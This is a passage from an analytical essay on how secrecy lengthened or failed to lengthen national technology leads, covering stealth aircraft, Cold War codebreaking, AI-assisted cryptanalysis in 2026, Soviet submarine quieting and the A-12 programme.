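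Both governments keep the measured radar cross-sections secret, so outsiders have to rely on photographs and the occasional document. A patent filed by the Su-57's maker gives an average cross-section of between 0.1 and 1 square metre, compared with 10 to 15 for an older Russian fighter. This improvement would shorten the detection range by a factor of only about two to three and a half. In 1984 the CIA thought the Soviets could achieve a similar reduction from the front by coating existing fighters. Western analysts have pointed to the Su-57's uneven panels and partly visible engine parts. Rostec says that designers no longer treat stealth as a goal in itself, a position that fits the limited stealth Russia has been able to achieve.

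Analysts generally consider the J-20 stealthier than the Su-57, at least from the front, but think its rear and sides reflect more radar than the F-22's. China has probably built several hundred J-20s, while Russia has a few dozen Su-57s. The J-20 is the more serious rival, although any precise figure for its radar cross-section from outside China is a guess.

### What secrecy added to the lead

The shape of the F-117 became public in November 1988, eleven years after Have Blue's first flight. In the bookkeeping model, secrecy cannot gain more time than passes before the leak, so hiding the shape accounts for at most eleven of the 32 years between the first flights of Have Blue and the Su-57. For the next two decades, Russian and Chinese engineers could look at the aircraft and read the theory, but still had no stealth aircraft of their own.

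They did lack the details of materials and manufacture, which the United States kept secret for longer. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from this secrecy and how much from the difficulty of the work. Panels had to fit with unprecedented precision, and the absorbing materials changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity. Designers and production workers solved these problems by talking every day in the same building, and much of what they learned was tacit.

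Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, claimed that the Soviets could not have built his earlier SR-71 spy plane even from the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium. He was wrong about the titanium, since the Soviet Union was building submarine hulls out of it by the late 1960s. His broader point, that having a design is not enough to build it, holds up better. China had stolen files, help from a B-2 engineer and possibly access to the F-117 wreck in Serbia, but the J-20 still entered service 19 years after the F-117 came down. The Soviet Union had copied the Nene engine in less than three years. The comparison is a little unfair to China, which was designing a new aircraft, but it fits Andrea and Mauro Gilli's argument that modern weapons have become harder to imitate.

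Money and priorities mattered at least as much as secrecy. The Soviet Union had less use for stealth in the 1970s, and after it collapsed in 1991, Russia could afford very little. In the 1980s China was still building fighters derived from Soviet designs of the 1950s. Neither country would have had a stealth fighter in 1995 even if the United States had kept nothing secret.

Secrecy may have done more to delay countermeasures than to delay copies. An opponent who knows an aircraft's radar cross-section from every angle and at every frequency can choose the right radars and put them in the right places. Perry said in 1980 that the new line was meant to withhold information that could help the Soviets do this. Iraq's air defences could not counter the F-117 in 1991, two years after the Pentagon had shown the public what it looked like.

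Secrecy most likely gained the United States a few years over the Soviet Union. If the United States had published the Have Blue design in 1977, Soviet engineers might have begun serious work then instead of in the early 1980s. Soviet military research lost most of its money after 1991, so a programme that started a few years late may have run out of funds before it could produce an aircraft. In that case, a normally modest delay contributed to a very long American lead, though the officials who kept the secret could not have planned on the Soviet collapse.

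## Codebreaking: a lead that ends when the target learns of it

A codebreaking method can lose nearly all its value once the target learns of it, because the target can switch to another cipher. A stealth aircraft, by contrast, is still hard to detect after its opponents have seen it. However, cryptanalysis (finding ways to read encrypted messages without the key) is also unusually easy to hide. Codebreakers can work for decades in a locked building on copies of intercepted messages, whereas a bomber has to fly over the enemy at some point.

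A codebreaking lead can end when the target learns that someone is reading its messages, or when it replaces its cipher for unrelated reasons. It can also end when outsiders find the same weakness and publish it.

Cryptanalysis also differs from engines and bombs in how quickly a follower can use a leak. A good mathematician can understand a new method from a short paper, so the absorption time, A, is often close to zero. The gain from secrecy in the bookkeeping model then becomes min(I, L), which is the whole of the lead. This is the opposite of the Soviet computer case, where the manuals were on sale and the lead lasted anyway. (Some methods need huge computers or a supply of intercepted messages, and those still take time to match.)

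### The Soviet cipher changes of 1948

By 1948 American and British codebreakers could read several important Soviet cipher systems. In late October of that year the Soviet Union began to replace them, and the codebreakers lost one system after another, according to CrimeReads' *It was known in intelligence lore as "Black Friday"*. Soviet headquarters in Germany and Austria also switched their communications with Moscow from ultrahigh-frequency radio to landlines, which were much harder to intercept. The new ciphers on the remaining radio links proved nearly impossible to break.

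The codebreakers called this Black Friday. *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* describes a single coordinated overhaul on 29 October 1948. But according to *The Korean War*, a history by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency founded in 1952, cryptanalysts tended to lump several separate losses together under that name. The NSA's account fits better with the other evidence that the systems disappeared one at a time.

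Soviet intelligence recruited William Weisband as an agent in 1934, and after the war he worked in the Russian section of the US Army's codebreaking agency. Gonzalez (2020) writes that Weisband became its lead Russian translator, responsible for decrypted Soviet messages. He could do great damage without understanding the mathematics, simply by telling Moscow which systems the Americans were reading.

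The FBI found evidence in 1950 that Weisband had spied in the early 1940s. He lost his job and served a year in prison for contempt of a grand jury, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage, probably because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking. The government said nothing publicly about the case for nearly 50 years, according to *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*, which calls Weisband's spying the most damaging penetration in the history of American intelligence.

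That ranking assumes the Soviet Union would otherwise have kept its old ciphers for years. US Navy investigators thought at the time that the changes were a routine upgrade, which would fit the replacement of one system after another. But the simultaneous move from radio to landlines looks more like alarm. Weisband's warning was probably the main cause, though some of these systems might soon have been replaced anyway.

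Weisband also betrayed VENONA, the American project to read Soviet intelligence messages from the 1940s. Soviet clerks had enciphered those messages with lists of random digits. This method is unbreakable if each list is used only once, but a wartime shortage had led the Soviets to issue some lists twice. Moscow could correct this mistake in future messages, but the Americans already had copies of the old ones. The decrypts led investigators to the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs in 1949, and the Americans kept working on the old messages until 1980.

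### Breaking a toy cipher

Even if the target never learns that someone is reading its messages, other mathematicians can find the method. The best-documented example is differential cryptanalysis, which compares how a cipher encrypts two slightly different messages. A toy cipher with three-bit messages shows how this works.

The cipher uses an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. The secret key has two three-bit parts, A and B. To encrypt a message, the sender XORs it with A, looks up the result in a public table, and XORs the table's output with B.

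| Table input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table output | 011 | 110 | 000 | 101 | 111 | 001 | 010 | 100 |

Suppose A is 110 and B is 011. The message 000 becomes 110 after the first step, 010 after the second and 001 after the third. An attacker knows the table but not the key, and can persuade the sender to encrypt a few messages of the attacker's choice.

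The attacker first asks for the encryptions of 000 and 100, and receives 001 and 011. The two messages differ only in their first bit, and the XOR with A preserves that difference, whatever A is, because it flips the same bits in both. B cancels out in the same way at the other end. The attacker therefore knows that two table inputs with a difference of 100 gave outputs with a difference of 010 (the XOR of 001 and 011). Only one pair of inputs in the table does this, 010 and 110. Since 000 XOR A is A, the message 000 entered the table as A itself, so A is either 010 or 110.

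The attacker then asks for the encryption of a third chosen message, 001, and receives 111, which differs from the encryption of 000 by 110. When two inputs to the table differ only in their last bit, the table gives that output difference only if both inputs begin with 1. So A is 110. The table turns 110 into 010, and 000 was encrypted as 001, so B is 011 and the attacker has the whole key.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for unclassified data in 1977, repeats a much larger version of this process 16 times with eight tables. The attacker can't see the differences between rounds and has to guess them. The guesses can be right because the tables produce some differences more often than others. For one DES table, a particular input difference can produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and one of those eight occurs for a quarter of the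 input pairs with that difference. The attacker follows the most likely difference from round to round and encrypts enough pairs of messages for the whole sequence to occur at least once.

### What IBM knew in 1974

IBM designed DES around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA. The government published DES in full but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the cipher's tables hid a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

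Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and the rest of the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the DES tables to resist it. One of their rules was that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 input pairs with a given difference, which limits the attacker's chance to one in four at each table. Other rules forced any chain of differences to pass through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round. Over 12 rounds that makes about 19 tables, so the chance that the whole chain holds is at most about one in 4^19, or one in 275 billion.

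Coppersmith was defending his own work, but Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who rediscovered the method, had found much the same thing. They devised the first published attack on full DES that was faster than trying every key, but it was impractical because it needed about 140 trillion chosen messages. Biham and Shamir (1993) reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. They could break an eight-round version in two minutes on a personal computer.

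IBM kept the technique secret after talking to the NSA. By most accounts the agency asked it to, although Coppersmith doesn't say who made the decision. The reason he gives is that explaining the design would have revealed a method that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost some of its advantage over other countries. Biham and Shamir later broke or weakened several ciphers whose designers apparently didn't know the method, including FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT. An agency that had the method earlier could have read messages in such ciphers, but there is no public evidence that the NSA did.

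The NSA probably knew the technique before IBM did, since it had many more cryptanalysts and evidently recognised the value of what IBM had found. The direct evidence is poor. In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, Farquhar (2008) recalled asking an Australian intelligence officer when the English-speaking allies had discovered it. The officer believed that Gus Simmons, an American cryptographer, had publicly said that the NSA knew of it in about 1965. Farquhar couldn't find the statement.

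The lead can therefore be reliably dated from 1974. Biham and Shamir began their work in 1988, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers soon followed. That gives a lead of about 16 years. Biham and Shamir's figure of 18 years is the length of the IBM team's silence, which includes about two years after the method was public.

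This is a lead over the open literature. Nobody outside the secret agencies knows how long the lead over the Soviet Union was, because Soviet codebreakers didn't publish either. They may have found differential cryptanalysis in 1970, or they may never have found it.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, made a larger discovery, public-key cryptography, but got less from it. With an ordinary cipher, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange messages, so armies and embassies sent keys by courier. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key secret, the only practical way to decrypt it.

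James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that two people could, in principle, exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method that relied on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Malcolm Williamson followed in 1974 with a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ shelved all three results because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time and the agency already had couriers to deliver keys.

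Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the system now called RSA, which is essentially Cocks's. GCHQ did not make its work public until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ had the idea six years early but never had a working system in service, so it had no lead under the definition used for weapons. The Americans were thinking about strangers who wanted to do business over computer networks and could not send each other couriers. They also saw that the same mathematics could provide digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. GCHQ's published papers show no sign that its mathematicians had noticed this. More people would have looked for uses if GCHQ had not kept the idea secret.

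### How outsiders caught up

In 1970 hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography. University researchers then got a serious cipher to attack in DES and a new branch of mathematics in public-key cryptography. Regular international conferences began in the early 1980s, despite American attempts to restrict academic work on the subject. The people who made differential cryptanalysis public came from several countries. Bert den Boer published some of the ideas in 1988 in an attack on an early version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir also began with FEAL, and a design by Ralph Merkle, an American, led them to extend their attack.

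Later leads seem to have been shorter. In 1993 the American government published SHA, an NSA design that condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint. It issued a slightly altered version in 1995, explaining only that the change corrected a flaw. In 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack on the original that did not work on the altered version.

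| Discovery | Known in secret by | Public discovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 (GCHQ) | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA-type encryption | 1973 (GCHQ) | 1977 | 4 years |
| Key agreement over an open line | 1974 (GCHQ) | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 (IBM) | 1990 | 16 years |
| Flaw in the first SHA | 1995 (NSA) | 1998 | 3 years |

The table can't give a typical lead because it includes only discoveries that outsiders eventually made and that the secret holders either admitted or, in the case of SHA, revealed by fixing the flaw. It leaves out any method that the NSA found in 1980 and still has to itself, and those leads would be the longest. The dates for the secret discoveries are also the latest possible ones.

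The public may have been ahead of the NSA on one important point. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published linear cryptanalysis, which needed fewer messages to break DES than the differential method did. DES had no special protection against it. Either the NSA didn't know about this attack in the 1970s, or it knew and let IBM design the cipher without telling it. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether the differential method was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew, he refused to answer.

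The NSA itself came to rely on outsiders' designs. The American government chose the successor to DES through an open international competition, which two Belgians won in 2000. In 2003 the NSA approved their cipher for Top Secret information.

Secret agencies could still surprise the academics. In 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, spying software that newspapers attributed to the United States and Israel. It carried a forged digital certificate that made it look like genuine Microsoft software. From this one certificate, the Dutch cryptanalyst Marc Stevens worked out that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of a known attack on an obsolete fingerprint function. By deploying the software, they had left evidence of their method where outsiders could eventually examine it.

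### Computing power, access and rigged machines

The agencies also had advantages that published research could not remove, such as money for computers. DES has 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and in 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. Few organisations besides the NSA could have paid for one. This advantage shrinks as computers get cheaper, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a DES-breaking machine for under $250,000.

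Agencies can also read messages without breaking the cipher. The documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 revealed hacking, back doors in hardware and standards, and bulk collection of unencrypted messages. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the documents contained very little about codebreaking itself. The NSA may have guarded its best methods even from most people with clearances, or it may have had fewer such methods than outsiders imagined.

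The longest-lasting advantage of this kind came from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970, and the NSA helped weaken many of its machines so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. Over the decades the firm sold to more than 120 countries. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept its stake until 2018, and journalists exposed the operation in 2020.

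Many governments kept buying Crypto AG's machines despite several warnings. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan publicly described the contents of Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, and Libya was a Crypto AG customer. Iran, another customer, grew suspicious and in 1992 arrested a company salesman, who knew nothing about the real owners. Customers stayed because they had no proof, changing suppliers was expensive, and few had cryptographers good enough to find a well-hidden weakness. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation gave Washington no direct intelligence on its two main rivals.

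Rigging a public standard worked less well, because it drew much more expert scrutiny than a rigged machine in an embassy in Tehran. In 2006 the American government approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have built in a back door. The generator remained an approved standard until after the Snowden leaks, but by then cryptographers had been wary of it for years.

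### AI models find new weaknesses

By 2026 AI models were also doing cryptanalysis. On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published AI-assisted findings about lattice cryptography. This is the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which are government-approved ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, according to Soghoian, so publishing it put no one's messages at risk.

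In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice work.

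On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies had already warned that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once.

Officials could not get thousands of organisations to replace their ciphers without giving a reason, so they have disclosed that the discovery exists but tried to keep its design secret. A warning can also help rivals work out where to look. Soghoian reports that one cryptographic engineer tried to infer the hidden discovery from the list of methods in the NSA's guidance. The government has not confirmed the engineer's guess, but a foreign agency could try the same with the list.

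It is also unclear whether the discovery was new to the NSA. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid. His centre is part of GCHQ, so he is well placed to know, but if GCHQ or the NSA had been using the weakness for years, he would hardly have disclosed that. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had been using it, but offers no evidence that it had. If it had, the companies ended a codebreaking lead that nobody outside the agencies knew about. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, also reports Soghoian's view that outsiders can never tell whether the offensive or defensive side of the NSA is making the decisions.

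### The request for a pause

The NSA also wanted to slow the research. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December) that officials and the companies had been holding private talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause this work, partly because they feared China could steal it.

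VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. Reuters, citing two anonymous sources, reported that all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The same sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and give the agency the first look at important findings.

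Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, accepted part of this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026) supported careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, so that defenders have time to respond. But she objected to slowing the research itself, because that does not stop potential adversaries from making similar discoveries. She also argued that people come to trust ciphers that survive attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though this gives her no obvious reason to prefer either side. Anthropic and OpenAI repeated her point about adversaries in their joint statement, even though both had reportedly paused their own work.

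The case for a pause depends on how soon others would find the weaknesses on their own. A paused project produces nothing new to steal, so a pause raises L, the time before a useful leak, but does not change I, the time a rival needs alone. In 1974, when a public research community barely existed, silence gained about 16 years. In 2026, two companies found weaknesses separately, apparently within months of each other, and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones.

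Those facts suggest that I is now much shorter, but they don't prove it is 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't say they had found the same weaknesses, and a rival with an equally good model would still need the computing power and have to know what to try. The 90-day figure is also for models in general, not for their skill at cryptanalysis. Even so, Goldwasser is more convincing about a long pause, which would delay the American search for weaknesses but not the Chinese one. Withholding the methods for some months makes more sense, since defenders can use the time to replace their ciphers.

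Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their ciphers in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. New ciphers won't protect what has already been sent. In the release that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, much as the Americans had kept copies of the VENONA messages.

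## Hiding a rival's weakness from it: submarine noise

From about 1960 until the late 1970s, the US Navy could follow Soviet nuclear submarines across whole oceans because they were noisy. Like a codebreaking lead, this was one the Soviet Union could end once it understood how well the Americans could hear its submarines. But quietening a submarine takes much longer than changing a cipher, and the first quiet Soviet boats appeared about ten years after an American spy began selling naval secrets to Moscow. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union also bought Western machines for making quieter propellers. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before those machines arrived, although the machines are often credited with closing the gap.

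### Listening for submarines

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the sounds a vessel makes. It sends out nothing, so the target can't tell that anyone is listening. Active sonar sends out a pulse, which can alert the target, and waits for the echo.

A moving submarine makes a broad rushing noise, and its pumps, gears and propeller blades add steady hums at particular frequencies. The sea's noise is spread across all frequencies, so if a sonar operator filters out everything except a narrow band around one hum, most of the sea noise disappears and the hum remains. Early nuclear submarines were easy to detect this way because their reactors needed coolant pumps that never stopped, whereas a diesel submarine could switch to its batteries.

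The deep ocean also has a layer that traps low-frequency sound and carries it for thousands of kilometres. American scientists described this layer openly in 1948. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2003) recounts that the Navy then laid 1,000-foot lines of hydrophones on the seabed to use it. The Navy tested the first line in the Bahamas in 1951 and had lines along both American coasts by 1958. The network, called SOSUS (Sound Surveillance System), had 22 stations by 1974. In July 1962 hydrophones off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine passing through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

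SOSUS also showed the Americans how loud their own boats were. In 1961 it tracked the missile submarine *George Washington* across the Atlantic. American designers were already working on the problem. In the *Thresher* class, from 1960, they mounted the engines and other machinery on a flexible raft so that less vibration reached the hull. Crews in quiet submarines could also hear better, and they learned to trail Soviet boats without being noticed. In 1972 the USS *Guardfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine in the Pacific for more than three weeks.

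### What a 20-decibel cut does

Engineers compare noise levels in decibels:

cut in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(old sound power ÷ new sound power)

A 20-decibel cut leaves a hundredth of the sound power, because the logarithm of 100 is 2. The effect on detection range depends on how the sound spreads. If it spreads in every direction, it weakens with the square of the distance, so a hundredth of the power gives a tenth of the range. In the deep sound layer it spreads mainly sideways and weakens roughly in proportion to distance, so the range falls to about a hundredth. The table applies these rules to a submarine that could originally be heard at 100 kilometres in the first case and 1,000 in the second. It leaves out the sound that seawater absorbs.

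| Noise cut | Sound power left | Range, spreading in all directions | Range, deep sound layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 100 km | 1,000 km |
| 10 decibels | 1/10 | 32 km | 100 km |
| 13 decibels | 1/20 | 22 km | 50 km |
| 20 decibels | 1/100 | 10 km | 10 km |

Radar signals travel to an aircraft and back, so a stealth aircraft needs a 10,000-fold cut in its radar echo to reduce detection range tenfold. Submarine noise travels only one way, so a submarine designer needs at most a hundredfold cut in noise for the same reduction. The engineers behind SOSUS understood from the start that quieter submarines could make it largely useless.

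### What the Navy kept secret

The Navy hid how well SOSUS worked. Intelligence officers guarded its data and were reluctant to share it even with the crews who hunted submarines. When those crews followed up a SOSUS detection, they used only passive methods so that the Soviet captain would not notice. *Conceal or Reveal?* calls military advantages that depend on secrecy "clandestine capabilities".

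The general idea of how to quiet a submarine was much less secret. In 1965 Robert Morse, the Navy's assistant secretary for research, told a congressional hearing that American submarines had become quiet through attention to every piece of machinery. He said there were "no secrets or no real magic" in the technology and expected the Soviets to follow.

The Soviets were slow to quiet their submarines. Those that entered service from 1968 were still loud, and by some measures the American advantage over them had grown by the early 1970s. American naval experts staked their reputations on a prediction that new Soviet missile submarines would be quiet in 1976. They were wrong, and one official admitted that they "lost a lot of credibility".

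Ignorance may not fully explain this. Ira Dyer, an acoustics expert at MIT, said in 1987 that for a long time the Soviets "didn't seem to give a damn" about noise, according to The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020). Soviet officers could have known that their boats were noisy without realising that the Americans were regularly following them.

### The Walker ring

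John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, could tell the Soviets about their submarines' noise. He began selling them secrets in 1967 or 1968 and continued until his arrest in 1985. After he retired from the Navy in 1976, he relied on people he had recruited, including Jerry Whitworth, another communications specialist. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* says the ring enabled the Soviet Union to read encrypted American naval messages from 1967 to 1984, and compares this with Britain's reading of German naval codes in the Second World War.

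The ring's material helped Soviet intelligence learn how well SOSUS tracked submarines at long range, according to DOSITS's *The Cold War*, a history from an educational website on underwater sound. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded that the Soviet Union had also gained data on weapons, sensors and tactics (USNI News, 2014).

The Soviet navy changed its tactics first. In 1975 it moved some of its best attack submarines from the Mediterranean to the western Atlantic, perhaps to protect the missile submarines there. Later in the decade its exercises focused on guarding missile submarines close to home. Cote writes that American analysts could not explain the change until Walker's spy ring was exposed in 1985 and they learned that his information had shown Moscow how vulnerable those submarines were. Walker's information was probably not the only reason. From 1973 new Soviet missiles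 could reach the United States from Arctic waters, so the submarines carrying them no longer had to pass SOSUS.

The Victor III, an attack submarine that entered service in 1978, was the first Soviet class quiet enough to surprise the US Navy. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, later told Congress that the Navy had misjudged how noisy these boats were and that they were "very hard to find". According to The National Interest, some naval circles supposedly called them "Walker submarines".

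No one has proved as much as the nickname implies. Soviet engineers could have measured their own submarines' noise, and Americans had expected them to reduce it since the early 1960s. But Walker's information would have given the Soviet navy a strong argument for spending money on quietening, which it needed because the work was expensive and the shipyards belonged to other powerful ministries. Spying could not supply the strict quality control that quiet submarines also required. The American submarine *Gurnard* was built to a quiet design but turned out surprisingly noisy. Investigators traced the noise to many small imperfections in contractors' parts rather than a single fault, and fixing it took strict quality control at every supplier.

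### The propeller machines

In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, agreed to sell four machines for milling ships' propellers to a Soviet trade organisation for $17.4 million. Each machine was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, with a computer controlling movement along nine axes at once, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. CoCom rules prohibited the sale of such machines to the Soviet Union, so both companies told their governments that the equipment was simpler than it was.

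A Leningrad shipyard had two of the machines in place by December 1983 and the others later. Toshiba Machine also sold the yard four smaller five-axis machines, all working by late 1984. These were even better suited to making submarine propellers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*.

The CIA learned of the machines in 1986, and the sale became a scandal in Washington the following year. Critics alleged that the sale had quickly made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter, a cut of 13 decibels. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Popular accounts such as The National Interest's *Russia's Akula-Class Submarines Were Stealth Sharks (Thanks to Japan)* still repeat the story.

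The dates suggest that Soviet submarines began getting quieter before the machines could have helped. In 1985 Norway's chief of defence named the Typhoon, Oscar, Sierra and Akula classes as quieter than older Soviet submarines. The second Typhoon and the second Oscar were launched in 1982, according to the CIA's *Soviet Submarine Construction Program During 1982*.

| Soviet class | First at sea | Timing relative to the machines |
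|---|---|---|
| Victor III | 1978 | about three years before the contract |
| Oscar | by 1981 | about two years before the first installation |
| Typhoon | by 1982 | at least a year before the first installation |
| Akula | about 1985 | a year or two after the first installation |

Only the Akula, an attack submarine, appeared late enough for the new machines to have helped it from the start. A nuclear submarine takes years to design and build, so its designers must have settled most of the design before the first machine was running. But a propeller is a separate part, and the builders could have fitted one made on the new machines.

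Cote credits the Toshiba machines with this last step. The US Navy could still find the Victor III by listening for the low-frequency tones of its propeller, which suggests that Soviet engineers had already quietened much of the machinery, probably with rafts like the *Thresher*'s. In Cote's account, the machines then allowed the engineers to make propellers with swept-back blades that reduced those tones. The Akula combined these propellers with the methods already used in the Victor III, and could evade SOSUS.

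The order mattered because the propeller-making machines would have done little for the loud submarines of 1968. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a submarine's machinery produces 100 units of sound power and its propeller 10. A propeller that is ten times quieter cuts the total from 110 to 101, which is less than half a decibel. If the engineers first reduce the machinery noise to 1 unit, the same propeller cuts the total from 11 to 2, or more than 7 decibels. Real sonar can pick out the propeller's tone separately, so a better propeller would help the louder submarine somewhat more than these totals suggest.

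Cote may still give the machines too much credit. Norwegian experts thought that Soviet workers could already make quiet propellers by slower methods, as American yards still finished theirs largely by hand. They thought the machines mainly let the Soviet Union make more quiet propellers. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Toshiba employees said they had seen a French machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" at the Leningrad yard. Norway and Toshiba both had reason to play down the damage, but their claims are plausible and fit the earlier Soviet progress.

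The Americans who stressed the damage had interests too. Many Defense Department officials used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines and submarine detection, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account. The Pentagon's export-control office was meanwhile trying to stop Congress from loosening trade rules. John Lehman, the Navy secretary, put much of the blame on Walker instead.

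### How the lead narrowed

The Soviet Union took much longer to make use of Walker's information than of Toshiba's machines. Its navy was changing its tactics about seven years after Walker began spying, but it fielded the Victor III only after about ten years and the Akula after about 17. The first machines were installed less than three years after the contract, and they could contribute to a new submarine soon afterwards because Soviet engineers had already done most of the other work.

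SOSUS first detected a Soviet nuclear submarine in 1962. Under the bookkeeping model, hiding the system's success gained the United States at most about six years if Walker's earliest material made the problem clear to Moscow, or perhaps about ten if Moscow understood only when it began designing the Victor III. The rest of the American lead came from the difficulty of quieting submarines and the low priority the Soviets gave it.

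Norwegian defence researchers estimated that the noise of Soviet submarines had halved every three years since the late 1960s. If they meant sound power, that is about one decibel a year, or 20 decibels in two decades. Progress was probably less steady, given how loud the new boats of 1976 were, but no single purchase explains the quieting.

By the mid-1980s the Akula was about as quiet as the American *Sturgeon* class of 1967 and the early *Los Angeles* boats of the 1970s. The newest American submarines were still quieter, and Soviet missile submarines remained louder than the Akula. Even so, one participant recalled that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find a single Akula and keep contact with it.

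## What secrecy costs inside weapons programmes

Compartmentation can slow the state that practises it, as the US Navy's reluctance to share SOSUS data with its own crews suggests. The bookkeeping model subtracts each year of delay to the leader from the gain from secrecy. Nobody has measured the delay across whole weapons programmes, but a few well-documented cases show how it arises.

### The A-12 and the lessons it may have missed

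The A-12 Avenger II was meant to be a stealthy attack aircraft for the US Navy's carriers. (It was unrelated to the Lockheed spy plane of the same number.) In January 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to develop it for at most $4.8 billion, with a first flight in June 1990. The Pentagon cancelled it on 7 January 1991. By then the two firms had spent $3.88 billion and the government had paid them $2.68 billion, but they had delivered no aircraft.

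The Air Force already had one stealth aircraft in service, the F-117, and another in development, the B-2. Both belonged to special access programmes that were at first closed to the A-12's builders. The firms sued, claiming that the government had withheld knowledge they needed. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. United States* (1996), the trial judge, Hodges, listed what they said they had lacked, including ways to estimate the aircraft's weight and to make parts from composites (light materials made from fibres and resin). They argued that this knowledge would have let them avoid "extensive, often duplicative efforts at great expense". They eventually got access to both programmes, but said it came too late.

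Their account fits what went wrong with the A-12, which was about 8,000 pounds overweight. *How the A-12 Went Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) reports that officials thought composites were the biggest problem and that neither firm had enough experience with them.

Government lawyers answered in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* that the firms had not been as ignorant as they claimed. General Dynamics had worked on a stealth design since the mid-1970s and had hired Lockheed, which built the F-117, as a subcontractor. In their bid, the firms had boasted of "real world experience" with stealth. Before they signed the contract, the Navy warned them that they were underestimating the aircraft's weight by thousands of pounds. They rejected the warning and put off a better estimate, largely for business reasons, then found within six months that the Navy was right.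 When they admitted in June 1990 that they were in trouble, they asked for more time and money but did not mention secret programmes.

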